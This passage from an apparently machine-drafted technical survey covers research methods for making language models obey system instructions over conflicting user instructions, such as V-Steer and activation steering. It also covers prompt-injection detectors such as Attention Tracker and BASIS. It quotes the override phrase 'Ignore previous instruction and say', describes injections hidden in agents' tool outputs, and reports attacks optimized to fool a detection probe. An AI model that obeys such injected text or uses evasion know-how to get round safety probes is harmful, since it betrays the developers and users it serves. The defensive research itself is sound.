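The pronoun task is the most relevant of these tests to system instructions because it is the only one in which the marked text is an instruction. On that task, SEKA scored slightly below marking the instruction with double asterisks in the prompt, with 95.2 against 95.8 on Qwen3-4B and 98.7 against 98.9 on Qwen3-14B. SEKA redirects attention with little overhead, but none of the tests includes a conflict between a system message and a user message, and no published result shows that SEKA makes a model follow the system message in such a conflict.

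### V-Steer step by step

V-Steer was built for that conflict. It needs two marked spans, the privileged instruction and its rival, and uses direct logit attribution to decide where to edit. For "answer in English" and "answer in French", it works as follows:

1. **Prefill.** The model processes the prompt as usual. The program keeps the cached values, the attention weights of the last prompt token, and the logits for the first token of the reply.
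2. **Attribution.** The program takes the most likely first token, here "Je", and its output vector $\mathbf{r}$. In each head, source token $t$ contributes
$$c_t = \alpha_t\,\left(W_O^\top\mathbf{r}\right)\cdot\mathbf{v}_t$$
to the logit of "Je", where $W_O$ is the matrix that maps the head's output back into the residual stream. Adding up $c_t$ over each span gives $\phi_{\text{sys}}$ and $\phi_{\text{user}}$.
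3. **Selection.** The program selects a head if $\phi_{\text{user}}$ exceeds $\phi_{\text{sys}}$ by more than a small threshold. Where several query heads share one set of values, one such head is enough to select the whole set.
4. **Editing.** In the selected heads, it multiplies the stored values of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the user instruction by 0.25.
5. **Decoding.** The model writes its reply from the edited cache, with no further intervention.

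The attribution leaves out indirect effects, such as information that passes through later layers before reaching the output, and ignores the normalization the model applies to its hidden states. It is therefore a quick way to find heads worth editing, but it doesn't fully explain why the model produced "Je".

The extra work after prefill is small, and for long prompts it is about the same as generating one more token. But a program that kept every attention weight during prefill would need about 39 GB of memory for a 4,362-token prompt on Llama-3.1-8B. Zeng and colleagues suggest processing one layer at a time to avoid this. The attribution formula uses only the last token's weights, so a program could also recompute just those from the cached keys, which would take about 9 MB.

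The edit depends on both the system message and the user's message. A service that reuses one stored copy of its system message for every customer would therefore need a separate copy of the values for each steered conversation.

### The effect on one head

Multiplying a value by 3.5 has the same effect on a head's output as multiplying its attention weight by 3.5 and skipping the renormalization. In the example head from the previous section, the effective weights become:

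| | System instruction | User instruction | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| V-Steer | 0.175 | 0.0625 | 0.70 | 0.9375 |
| Attention steering, same factors | 0.187 | 0.067 | 0.747 | 1.00 |

The weight of everything else stays at 0.70, and the total no longer equals 1. Suppose each instruction is a single token, and that the system's value pushes the logit of "Je" by −1 per unit of weight and the user's by +2. Before the edit, the head contributes $0.05 \times (-1) + 0.25 \times 2 = +0.45$ from the two instructions. After the edit, it contributes $-0.175 + 0.125 = -0.05$, so it pushes slightly against the French opening.

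In this head, V-Steer and attention steering give similar results. They differ more when the system instruction already has a large share, which can happen in a selected head because the attributions depend on values as well as attention. If the shares start at 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40, V-Steer changes them to 1.75, 0.025 and 0.40, while attention steering changes them to 0.80, 0.01 and 0.18. V-Steer can raise a share above 1, which attention steering cannot do, and it leaves the question's contribution unchanged.

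Zeng and colleagues present this independence as an advantage, and within a single head it is. But the model normalizes the residual stream before the next layer, so if the system instruction's contribution grows enough, the question's contribution still becomes relatively smaller, even though no softmax has reduced it.

### Results when system and user disagree

On *Control Illusion*, V-Steer raised primary-constraint accuracy (in %) in every setting. In the last two columns, the system message repeats the writing task as well as giving its own constraint:

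| Model | Short prompts | Long prompts | Short, task repeated | Long, task repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8 → 83.5 | 10.8 → 79.8 | 6.6 → 85.6 | 7.3 → 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1 → 74.2 | 8.9 → 75.9 | 9.1 → 73.8 | 8.8 → 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.2 → 83.2 | 17.8 → 74.9 | 4.9 → 92.0 | 4.3 → 83.5 |

These are by far the largest improvements in precedence of any method so far, and they are too large for a quirk of wording to explain. But they depend on favourable conditions. V-Steer received the exact text of both constraints, which a product would have to identify. Zeng and colleagues also chose the multipliers using 30 invented conflicts that resemble those in the test, such as capitals against lowercase and a minimum length against a maximum.

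In every setting, V-Steer also scored higher than attention steering, which reached 58–79%. Zeng and colleagues gave both methods the same tuning budget, so the comparison is reasonably fair. They tried attention steering on the heads that attribution selects and on all heads. Since the two methods differ mainly in renormalization, V-Steer's lack of a cap is a plausible reason for its lead, but no experiment isolates the cap's effect.

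Like attention steering, V-Steer strengthens marked text regardless of its source. In another test, the user message contained both constraints, one attributed to a high-standing source, such as a CEO, and the other to a low-standing source, such as an intern. Zeng and colleagues boosted the low-standing constraint and suppressed the other. Obedience to the high-standing source fell from 31–61% to 8–23% across models and settings. Some replies may have satisfied neither constraint, so the fall does not prove that the models obeyed the low-standing source instead.

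*IHEval* gives a less flattering picture because its tasks are more varied. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B, with the no-conflict reference setting for comparison:

| Category | Task | Reference | Conflict | Conflict with V-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting rules | Single turn | 80.7 | 14.5 | 77.1 |
| Formatting rules | Multiple turns | 79.6 | 20.1 | 64.5 |
| Language tasks | Extraction | 84.4 | 21.8 | 51.6 |
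| Language tasks | Generation | 72.5 | 7.1 | 35.3 |
| Language tasks | Classification | 100 | 0.1 | 34.1 |
| Safety | Resisting hijacking | 70.2 | 19.2 | 58.7 |
| Safety | Protecting the system prompt | 68.2 | 11.3 | 19.4 |
| Tool use | Instruction that belongs to the tool's content | 85.1 | 7.8 | 4.3 |
| Tool use | Injected instruction | 91.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

V-Steer almost restored single-turn formatting to its reference level. *Control Illusion* also mostly tests formatting. On the language tasks, V-Steer recovered between a third and a half of the loss. It did little to stop users from extracting the system prompt. Zeng and colleagues suggest that steering a model to withhold information is harder than steering it to follow a specific constraint.

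Tool use did not improve at all. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of steering inside tool outputs, whose format varies by model. But the unsteered model scored only 7.9 and 0.0 on these two tasks even when the same content was divided among the roles without a conflict. Llama-3.1-8B seems unable to do the tasks in this format, so restoring precedence could not have helped much. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether V-Steer would work against injected instructions on a model that handles tools properly, and are no reason to rely on it.

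Larger models also gained. The average *IHEval* score rose from 29.1 to 53.8 on Qwen2.5-14B and from 42.8 to 63.8 on Qwen2.5-32B.

### Keys, values and what other tokens have copied

Ge and colleagues' results seem to favour editing keys over editing values. On Bias in Bios, editing keys raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 79.8% to 92.4%, compared with 82.4% for editing values. Editing both was no better than editing keys alone. These results are compatible with V-Steer's success because the edits are very different. Ge and colleagues strengthened part of the value along learned directions, using a gain of 0.10 when they combined it with key editing. V-Steer multiplies the whole value by 3.5 and also suppresses a rival. Nobody has compared key and value editing at similar strengths on conflicts between system and user.

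The timing of the edit also matters. SEKA changes keys as the model reads the prompt, so the tokens after a marked span respond to the edit. V-Steer must wait until prefill has finished, and by then the question's tokens may have copied information from "answer in French". In an experiment in *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026), a program updated the stored keys and values of one field in a prompt but left those of later tokens alone. The model's decision still followed the old value, because the later tokens' keys and values contained a conclusion based on it. One repair that worked was appending a line that announced the change and overrode earlier conclusions.

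V-Steer's high scores suggest that models still get simple constraints largely from the instruction itself when they start to reply. This is less certain for rules that require an early conclusion, such as whether a request falls within a permitted topic. The model may reach that conclusion before an edit to the instruction's stored values can affect it.

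## Choosing which text to mark, which heads to edit and when to intervene

Before a product can apply V-Steer or a similar method to a request, a program has to find the conflicting instructions, pick the heads to edit, and decide whether the request needs an edit. A poor choice can cancel the method's gain or make the model lose facts the user provided.

### Marking the text

Zeng and colleagues compared four ways to mark the privileged instruction and its rival:

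- **Exact constraints.** The program searches for the known wording of each constraint, usually 5 to 20 tokens.
- **Extraction by a language model.** A second model, either Claude Haiku 4.5 or Llama-3.1-8B, reads the prompt and copies out the two constraints.
- **Whole messages (V-Simple).** The program boosts the entire system message and suppresses the entire user message.
- **Automatic discovery (V-Auto).** The program sorts the heads of one layer into two clusters according to where the last prompt token attends. For each cluster, it finds the shortest stretch of text that receives a set share of the attention. It boosts the stretch that overlaps more with the system message and suppresses the other.

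These are Llama-3.1-8B's accuracies (in %) on *Control Illusion*:

| Prompts | Unsteered | Exact constraints | Whole messages | Automatic discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6.8 | 83.5 | 82.9 | 34.2 |
| Long | 10.8 | 79.8 | 82.8 | 44.4 |
| Short, task repeated | 6.6 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 57.5 |
| Long, task repeated | 7.3 | 79.2 | 49.0 | 52.3 |

Marking whole messages works about as well as marking exact constraints, except in the last row, where it drops to 49.0 and falls behind even automatic discovery. Zeng and colleagues write that it does better in every setting, and they don't explain the drop. The long task description in both messages may contribute, because it makes the constraint a smaller part of each marked span. But it can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B had no such drop. On those two models, automatic discovery never exceeded 38%.

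Extraction by a language model nearly matched the exact constraints when the model's instructions included one worked example, and varied more without it. The example came from the benchmark and matched the target prompt's type and length, which makes extraction easier than it would be in a product. The model can also return text that isn't in the prompt, so the program has to check each answer and look for the closest match in the prompt.

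Whole-message marking does much worse when the user's message contains material that the model needs. On the language tasks in *IHEval*, where the user supplies a text to process, Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.1 without steering, 45.5 with V-Steer's usual spans, 44.0 with automatic discovery and 15.4 with whole messages. On the safety tasks, where the model should mostly ignore what the user asks, whole-message marking raised Llama-3.1-8B's score to 61.5, compared with 39.1 for the usual spans. Some of that gain may be spurious, because Zeng and colleagues found that very strong steering can defeat hijacking attempts just by making the output incoherent.

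The spans usually marked on *IHEval* also depend on information that a product would lack. The benchmark's metadata includes the text of the conflicting instruction, and Zeng and colleagues wrote a different marking rule for each task category. In the language tasks, the program boosts the entire final user message, including the instruction that the model should disobey. To get similar results, a developer would need to know in advance what kind of conflict a request contains.

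### Picking the heads

PASTA's search for heads runs once per model. It steers one head at a time, ranks the heads for each task by the effect, and keeps only those in the top $k$ on every task. With $k = 400$ and four tasks, 53 of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads passed, and Zhang and colleagues got their best results with 50 to 100 heads. If the four rankings were unrelated, about 24 heads would have passed, so the tasks share some useful heads. But most heads in any one task's top 400 missed the top 400 on at least one other task, which is consistent with Vicuna-7B's larger gain from heads chosen for JSON alone.

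V-Steer instead chooses heads separately for each prompt by comparing how much the two spans contribute to the first word of the reply. Zeng and colleagues tested this attribution on Llama-3.1-8B by editing other sets of heads. They counted an output as collapsed if it repeated the same five-word sequence more than twice.

| Heads edited | Short | Short, task repeated | Long | Long, task repeated | Collapsed outputs |
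|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by attribution | 83.5 | 85.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 0.02% |
| Selected by gradients | 83.8 | 86.2 | 80.8 | 78.9 | 0.02% |
| All heads | 83.9 | 86.3 | 81.2 | 80.6 | 0.29% |
| A random half | 58.6 | 69.2 | 59.6 | 58.8 | 0.35% |
| All except the selected heads | 5.4 | 6.6 | 16.2 | 10.8 | 0.38% |

The gradient method also counts a head's indirect effects through later layers. The heads it selected worked about as well as V-Steer's, which suggests that V-Steer loses little by ignoring those effects.

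Editing every head was slightly more accurate than attribution in all four settings, so the reason to use attribution is its lower collapse rate. Both rates are low, though. If they cover all 4,800 prompts in the four settings, one output collapsed with attribution (0.02%) and fourteen collapsed when every head was edited (0.29%). A developer who finds attribution hard to implement could reasonably edit all heads and filter out repetitive replies.

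Editing only the heads that attribution didn't select achieves almost nothing (last row), which suggests that attribution finds the heads responsible for the failure. The strength of this evidence depends on how many heads attribution selects. If it selects nearly all of them, only a handful are edited in the last row, while a random half contains about half of the useful ones. The accuracies would then look much as they do even if the choice of heads hardly mattered, although this wouldn't explain the last row's high collapse rate. A better control would edit a random set of the same size as the selected one.

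### A stress test with older conversation turns

An individual's independent test, *Turn the knob. Watch the fact go* (Hugging Face, August 2026), found that attribution can select almost every head. The tester had written a rule into a production system prompt, and a user had talked the model out of following it 18 times out of 18. To see whether V-Steer could help, the tester built conversations with a similar conflict and ran them on ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

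In these conversations, the system prompt changes partway through. The user's turns before the change contain an outdated rule that conflicts with the current one, and a fact that the user later asks about, such as a flight time or an order number. The program suppresses every turn older than the last change to the system prompt. It doesn't search for the outdated rule itself, because a production system would have access only to each turn's age.

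| Reduction in the older turns' values | Current rule wins, no boost | Current rule wins, system prompt ×4 | Facts lost, system prompt ×4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 13% | 2% |
| 50% | 45% | 63% | 4% |
| 65% | 54% | 68% | 12% |
| 75% | 58% | 68% | 29% |
| 95% | 61% | 69% | 77% |

A fact counts as lost if the correct word is no longer the model's most likely next word at the point where the answer should state it. The word that replaces it is often plausible, such as a made-up order number in the right format, so neither the user nor a simple filter would notice the error.

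Almost all of the benefit comes from mild suppression. Raising the reduction from 50% to 95% adds six points of adherence but loses another 73% of the facts. V-Steer's default reduction of 75% is already too strong for these conversations, because a reduction of 65% gives the same adherence and loses fewer than half as many facts.

The tester then checked whether the models lost the fact because of its location. The program treated the message containing the fact as one step newer, which put it just outside the suppressed span without changing the words or their order. At the strongest setting, recall of the fact rose from 11% to 100% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 6% to 100% on Qwen3-4B and from 0% to 94% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. This is strong evidence that the models lost the facts because the suppressed span contained them, not because steering damaged their memory in general.

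Attribution should have limited the damage by editing only heads that favour the outdated rule. Instead, it selected 96% of heads on Llama-3.1-8B. The cause is partly arithmetic, because V-Steer edits a set of stored values if any of the four query heads that share it favours the suppressed span. Individual query heads did so 50.4% of the time, which is close to a coin flip. If the four heads were independent coin flips, the rule would select

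$$1 - 0.5^4 = 93.75\%$$

of the sets. Swapping the two spans, so that the program looked for heads that favour the system prompt, still selected 95.8%. With spans this long, attribution therefore says almost nothing about which heads to edit. One head on Llama-3.1-8B gave 25% of its attention to the flight time and only 2% to the outdated rule, so suppressing it mostly removed the fact.

Raising the threshold so that the program edited only the most lopsided heads preserved every fact, but the model still followed the outdated rule 32 times out of 36.

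Despite these results, attribution may work on short, exact constraints, which give it a cleaner comparison. But the rule for shared values is the same in both cases, so the selected set may also be very large on *Control Illusion*. That would weaken the evidence from the head comparison above.

The two sources also disagree about boosting. *Turn the knob. Watch the fact go* concludes that boosting alone is useless, because multiplying the system prompt's values by four left adherence at 13%. Zeng and colleagues found that boosting alone had a large effect on Llama-3.1-8B. With whole messages marked, it raised accuracy on the short prompts from 6.8% to 42.5%. Also reducing the user's values by a quarter raised accuracy to 60.6%. They suggest that boosting matters more than suppression, based on tests on *IHEval*, but every setting they compared in those tests included some suppression.

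Several differences in setup could explain this. In *Control Illusion*, the rival constraint is in the only user message, next to a short writing task, while in the stress test it is in an older turn of a longer conversation. The 13% is also an average over ten mostly smaller models, whereas the 42.5% comes from one model. Neither source varies these conditions separately, so the reason for the disagreement is unknown.

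Both sources support combining the two edits. In the stress test, adding boosting to a 50% reduction raised adherence by 18 points, which contradicts the tester's remark that every point of adherence comes from suppression. But when the user had never stated the fact, boosting led some models to invent one.

The tester points out that Zeng and colleagues never compare V-Steer with an obvious alternative, deleting the rival text before the model reads it. Deleting text shifts the position of every later token, so the program would have to recompute their keys and values. The model also could no longer see a request that it should decline. In the stress test, deleting the older turns would delete the facts in them too. Keeping those facts would require something that can tell a rule from a fact, such as a second language model that reads everything the user writes.

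### Deciding when to intervene

When the system and user agree, steering has little to improve. In that situation, V-Steer lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average *IHEval* score by 2.0 points and its score for resisting hijacking by 8.6 points. A program could avoid these losses by steering only when there are signs of a problem, and the model's attention weights are one possible sign.

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, found that a successful prompt injection draws some heads' attention away from the original instruction and towards the injected one. Their detector looks for this shift at the last token of the prompt:

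1. GPT-4 writes 30 ordinary sentences. The program makes an attacked copy of each by adding "Ignore previous instruction and say" and a random word.
2. For each head, the program measures the total attention on the original instruction. It computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for the normal and attacked sentences.
3. It keeps a head if $\mu_{\text{normal}} - 4\sigma_{\text{normal}} > \mu_{\text{attack}} + 4\sigma_{\text{attack}}$, which means that the two groups barely overlap.
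4. For a new prompt, it averages the attention on the instruction over the kept heads. It flags the prompt if this focus score falls below a threshold.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head's attention averages 0.60 on normal sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and 0.20 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Four standard deviations below the normal average is 0.48, and four above the attacked average is 0.36. The head passes the test because 0.48 is higher than 0.36.

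On Llama-3-8B, the rule kept only 0.3% of heads, or about three. With those heads, the detector separated attacks from normal prompts on a public injection dataset with an AUC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 when it used every head. With a stricter rule that kept only 0.1% of heads, the AUC was 0.869.

The detector does much worse on agents. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides injections in the tool outputs of simulated agents. The detector's average AUC over five models was 0.57, close to guessing, and retraining it on AgentDojo examples raised this only to 0.62. On Qwen2-1.5B, about 42% of heads gave more attention to the user's task during an attack, and the detector's selection rule discards such heads. Kawasaki and Lee replaced the rule with a linear classifier that gives every head its own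 positive or negative weight, and the AUC rose to 0.94. But this classifier needs training examples from the same kind of agent. When trained on other datasets, it scored 0.62 to 0.65. They had only 51 AgentDojo samples, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the classifier clearly failed to transfer.

Optimized attacks are also harder to detect. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) used automated search to build injections that make a model leak private data from emails. On Gemma-2-9B, a version of the detector caught 87% of the injections from one search method and 69% from another, while wrongly flagging up to 10% of harmless emails. Hung and colleagues had reported an AUC of 0.99 for the same model on simpler attacks.

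Detecting an injection is also not quite what a steering program needs, because models ignore many injections without any help. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, published in August, try to predict which ones will succeed. For each head, they compute the attention competition ratio

$$\rho = \frac{S_{\text{ins}}}{S_{\text{ins}} + S_{\text{data}}}$$

where $S_{\text{ins}}$ is the last prompt token's total attention on the developer's instruction and $S_{\text{data}}$ is its attention on the untrusted data. (They also add a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) The ratio leaves out attention on the chat template's markers. A head that gives 0.10 to the instruction, 0.30 to the data and 0.60 to markers has a ratio of 0.25.

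Two logistic regression probes take the ratios of all heads as input. The existence probe estimates whether the data contains an injection and is trained on clean and attacked prompts. The breach probe estimates whether the model will follow an injection and is trained only on attacked prompts, which Qin and colleagues label by running the model once on each and checking its reply. BASIS rejects a request only if both probes exceed their thresholds, and it does so after prefill, before the model generates any text.

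Across six models and four tasks, the breach probe predicted which attacks would succeed with an average AUC of 0.953. The existence probe scored only 0.707 on the same predictions, so knowing that an injection is present is a poor guide to whether it will succeed. A single probe trained to predict success on all prompts scored 0.949, so using two separate probes improved prediction only slightly.

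The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on sentiment classification, with 500 attacks per template. Each template adds one feature to the one above it.

| Template | Attacks that succeed without a defence | Failed attacks that BASIS rejects anyway | Attacks that succeed despite BASIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the user message | 35.6% | 12.4% | 1.6% |
| Task moved to the system message | 53.0% | 8.9% | 3.8% |
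| Tags around the data | 8.6% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Label where the answer goes | 10.0% | 6.2% | 1.2% |
| Task repeated after the data | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Warning to ignore injections | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Attention Tracker rejected every failed attack under all six templates, so it would have blocked many requests that the model could have handled safely. Moving the task into the system message made Qwen3-8B more vulnerable, much as system placement made some models less obedient in the 41-conflict benchmark. When the task was repeated after the data, all 500 attacks failed, so a developer with this model and task would need neither a detector nor steering. Translation was harder to protect, and the breach probe still predicted, averaged over the six models, that about half of the attacks would succeed with the strongest template.

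The existence probe separated clean prompts from attacks perfectly, even for types of attack absent from its training data, but the test was easy. Every attack told the model to print a fixed string and ended with the same demand to output nothing else, so the probe may have responded partly to this shared wording. Attackers who can see the probe scores are also a serious threat. When Qin and colleagues optimized 50 attacks to fool the breach probe, 24% succeeded despite BASIS, compared with 0.6% of ordinary attacks against the same template.

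The two probes use largely different heads. On Qwen3-8B, the existence probe typically relies on about 10 of the model's 1,152 heads, and the breach probe on 100 to 300, with a mix of positive and negative weights. The heads that best reveal an injection may therefore be a poor choice for steering. The breach probe's heads may be better candidates, but its weights show only that these heads predict the outcome, not that they cause it.

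Qin and colleagues use the breach score to reject requests but do not test it as a trigger for steering. V-Steer would suit such a trigger because it also acts after prefill, so a program could read the score first and edit the stored values only if the score is high. SEKA would fit less well because it changes keys during prefill, before the score is available. If the score triggered steering, a false alarm would cause an unnecessary edit instead of a refusal. The probes would need new training data for conflicts between system and user instructions, since they have learned only from instructions hidden in data.

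## Adding a direction to activations so that the system instruction wins

Attention steering and V-Steer work on marked text, so they need a program to find the system instruction and the instruction that conflicts with it. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's hidden states, which requires no marking. The vector can represent one rule, such as "answer in English", or the general priority of system instructions over other instructions. A vector for general priority would be more useful because it would cover every rule in the system message, but it is harder to find.

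### How to build and add a vector

Researchers first used steering vectors to change broad qualities such as tone or honesty. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, extended the method to specific instructions. Their program runs the model on pairs of requests that differ in one instruction, such as a request for facts about Lionel Messi with and without a demand for valid JSON. It records the hidden state of the last prompt token at one layer, $\mathbf{x}_i^+$ with the instruction and $\mathbf{x}_i$ without it. The steering direction $\mathbf{u}$ is the average difference over $N$ pairs, rescaled to length 1:

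$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{x}_i^+ - \mathbf{x}_i\right), \qquad \mathbf{u} = \frac{\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

This is the difference of means. Averaging over many requests cancels most of what is specific to Messi and keeps what the JSON instruction contributes.

Another option is to train a linear probe on two groups of hidden states. Its weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ points in the direction in which the predicted probability of the first group rises fastest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives one way to scale it. With $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ as the weight vector rescaled to length 1, and $\boldsymbol\mu_+$ and $\boldsymbol\mu_-$ as the averages of the two groups, the steering vector is

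$$\mathbf{v} = \left[(\boldsymbol\mu_+ - \boldsymbol\mu_-)\cdot\hat{\mathbf{w}}\right]\hat{\mathbf{w}}$$

so adding it once moves a state as far along $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ as the distance between the two averages.

While the model runs, a program changes the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ at the chosen layer in one of two ways:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + (T - \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{u}$$

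Additive steering pushes every state by the same amount, while projection steering moves each state to a fixed level $T$ along the direction. If $T = 7$, projection steering pushes a state at 2 by 5 and a state at 6 by only 1. Stolfo and colleagues use projection steering for format instructions. They apply it at every token position and set $T$ to the average level in prompts that contain the instruction.

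The best layer has to be found by search. Stolfo and colleagues try several layers on held-out requests and discard any that produce unusually predictable text, a sign of repetition. They then use the most accurate remaining layer, or no vector if none beats the unsteered model. Guardieiro and colleagues, who used steering vectors as baselines for InstABoost, chose settings by both success and a fluency score.

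The number of examples matters too. According to *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), vectors built from 5 to 30 random examples vary so much that the variation hides real differences between ways of writing the training prompts. A vector is also specific to one model. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), instruction vectors transferred from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to a 9-billion-parameter one usually had a weak steering effect.

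### Vectors for single instructions

Stolfo and colleagues tested four small models on 163 prompts with format instructions. When the instruction was deleted from the prompt, the models complied by accident about 10% of the time, and adding the vector raised this to about 30%. When the prompt contained the instruction, adding the vector clearly helped two of the four models.

Vectors work well for instructions like "be brief", where the weight controls how short the response is. Raising the weight from 0 to 20 to 40 shortened Phi-3's plot for a film from 324 words to 81 to 23. Vectors work badly for some other instructions. A vector for "do not use this word" made the word more likely, because the instruction itself mentions it, so Stolfo and colleagues built a vector for including the word and subtracted it. A vector for "end with this exact sentence" cannot convey which sentence, because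 averaging erases details that vary between examples.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, reran the method and looked for the reason it falls short of a written instruction. They subtracted the hidden states of an ordinary run from those of a run with the instruction in the prompt. The written instruction changed the states of some reply tokens strongly and barely touched others, whereas a typical steering vector pushes them all equally. They therefore trained a small function to set the strength for each token:

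$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\max(0,\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)\,\mathbf{z}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the steering vector, and training sets $\mathbf{z}$, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ so that the model reproduces replies it wrote with the instruction. The table shows accuracy (in %) on format and language instructions:

| Model | Neither | Stolfo's vector | Learned strengths | Written instruction | Instruction and Stolfo's vector | Instruction and learned strengths |
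|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 11.9 | 29.0 | 62.8 | 72.5 | 81.7 | 89.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.6 | 39.1 | 54.9 | 66.8 | 79.0 | 83.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.8 | 19.8 | 62.7 | 61.8 | 62.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.4 | 30.8 | 66.1 | 85.7 | 88.7 | 93.1 |

Varying the strength from token to token matters more than training the vector. A vector trained on the same objective, but applied with the same strength at every token, scored only 10.7% to 19.0% without the instruction. Stolfo's vector usually helps when added to a written instruction but works poorly in place of one. The learned strengths add more, though on Mistral-7B they lowered a coherence score from 81.5 to 75.5.

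Both methods need new training data for every instruction. *DIAL* (2026) avoids this with one small network per model. The network takes any instruction as text and sets the direction and strength of the push for each token. It is trained to imitate contrastive decoding without a second run of the model, and generation keeps 96–99% of its normal speed. On Llama-3.1-8B, the network alone reached at most 47.5% on IFEval, compared with 73.6% for the written instruction alone. Together they reached 78.0% at the lowest strength but 71.2% at the highest. On Qwen2.5-7B, the combination never beat the written instruction alone.

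None of these tests includes a user who asks for the opposite of what the vector promotes. A vector for "answer in English" might well help in such a conflict, since it favours English no matter who asked for which language. But a system message usually contains many rules, and each would need its own vector. Stolfo and colleagues combined two vectors by adding them at separate layers, and they expected problems if the two instructions conflicted.

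### A vector taken from social consensus

*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) reported the first attempt at a vector for precedence. Llama-3.1-8B usually ignores the system message when it conflicts with the user's, but it tends to obey a constraint presented as having majority support, such as from "over 90% of professionals". Zeng measured how much each constraint contributed to the first word of the reply. The higher-ranked constraint contributed at least as much as the other in 71% of conflicts involving claimed majority support, but in only 6.5% of conflicts between system and user messages.

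Zeng therefore tried to make a system–user conflict look like a consensus conflict inside the model. The vector is the difference between the average states for the two kinds of prompt, taken at the last prompt token from the MLP output of layer 12:

$$\mathbf{v} = \boldsymbol\mu_{\text{cons}} - \boldsymbol\mu_{\text{sys}}, \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

The vector changed the replies without favouring the system message. In one test, the question was the capital of China, the system message specified fewer than 5 words, and the user message specified at least 30. The vector shortened the reply to 29 words at $\alpha = 7$ and turned it into nonsense at $\alpha = 10$. None of the replies Zeng prints has fewer than 5 words. When Zeng swapped the two constraints, the vector again shortened the reply, even though the system message now specified at least 30 words.

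A similar test counted uses of the word "like". At $\alpha = 8$, the model used it 20 times when the system message required at least 10 uses, and 339 times when the system message required fewer than two. With English in the system message and French in the user's, the reply began in French and later switched to English, with or without the vector.

As a control, Zeng added a random vector of the same length. The random vector also shortened the replies at high strengths in the first word-count test, but it left a one-word answer unchanged in the swapped version.

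Zeng concludes that the vector amplifies instruction following regardless of role. The examples support "regardless of role" much better than "amplifies instruction following". One reply uses "like" 339 times, which is a repetition loop that happens to satisfy one of the constraints, and the random vector's effect suggests that disruption alone causes some of the shortening. The steering evidence also consists of individual prompts rather than success rates.

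Zeng's probes suggest a reason for the failure. They predicted which constraint would win with an AUC above 0.89 for every kind of conflict, but the probe for system–user conflicts was nearly perpendicular to the probes for social conflicts. The model therefore seems to have no single direction for "the higher-ranked constraint wins" that would carry over from one kind of conflict to another. Another problem is that the subtraction compares two kinds of prompt rather than two outcomes, so the vector also contains every other difference between the prompts, including the presence of survey language.

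### Four conflicts at layer 12

Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared outcomes instead. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on system–user conflicts from their benchmark, recorded the hidden state of the last prompt token, and grouped the states by whether the reply went on to follow the system or the user. They then computed three directions:

- the difference of means, $\boldsymbol\mu_+ - \boldsymbol\mu_-$
- a rescaled version, $\Sigma^{-1}(\boldsymbol\mu_+ - \boldsymbol\mu_-)$, where $\Sigma$ describes how much the states vary within each group
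- the weights of a logistic regression

At their best layers, the three probes predicted the outcome with balanced accuracies of 0.81, 0.97 and 0.92. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two groups, so guessing gives 0.5.) A classifier that knew only which constraints were in conflict, their wording and which one was in the system instruction scored 0.80. The best probe scored 17 points higher, so the model's internal state contains information about which instruction will win before the model starts writing.

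For steering, they used four of the benchmark's 41 conflicts: JSON against plain English, bulleted against numbered lists, past against present tense, and "Hello" against "Greetings" as the first word. They ran each conflict in both directions, which gave eight cells. Each setting produced 96 replies per cell, or 768 in total. They trained a separate logistic regression on each conflict, and their most successful vector is the average of the four weight vectors, rescaled to length 1.

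| Vector added at layer 12 | Genuine compliance with the system |
|---|---|
| None | 0.132 |
| One conflict's classifier, $\alpha = 5$ | 0.11–0.26 |
| Average of the four classifiers, $\alpha = 5$ | 0.395 |
| Average of the four classifiers, $\alpha = 7$ | 0.530 |
| Direction that best separates the two groups | 0.156 |

The measure of genuine compliance excludes broken text, so repetition loops cannot explain the fourfold rise. Projection steering reached nearly the same peak, 0.522. In one example with the vector's sign reversed, the model obeyed the user even more thoroughly and expanded a one-line JSON answer into a nested one. These results are the best evidence so far that a single vector can change which instruction takes precedence.

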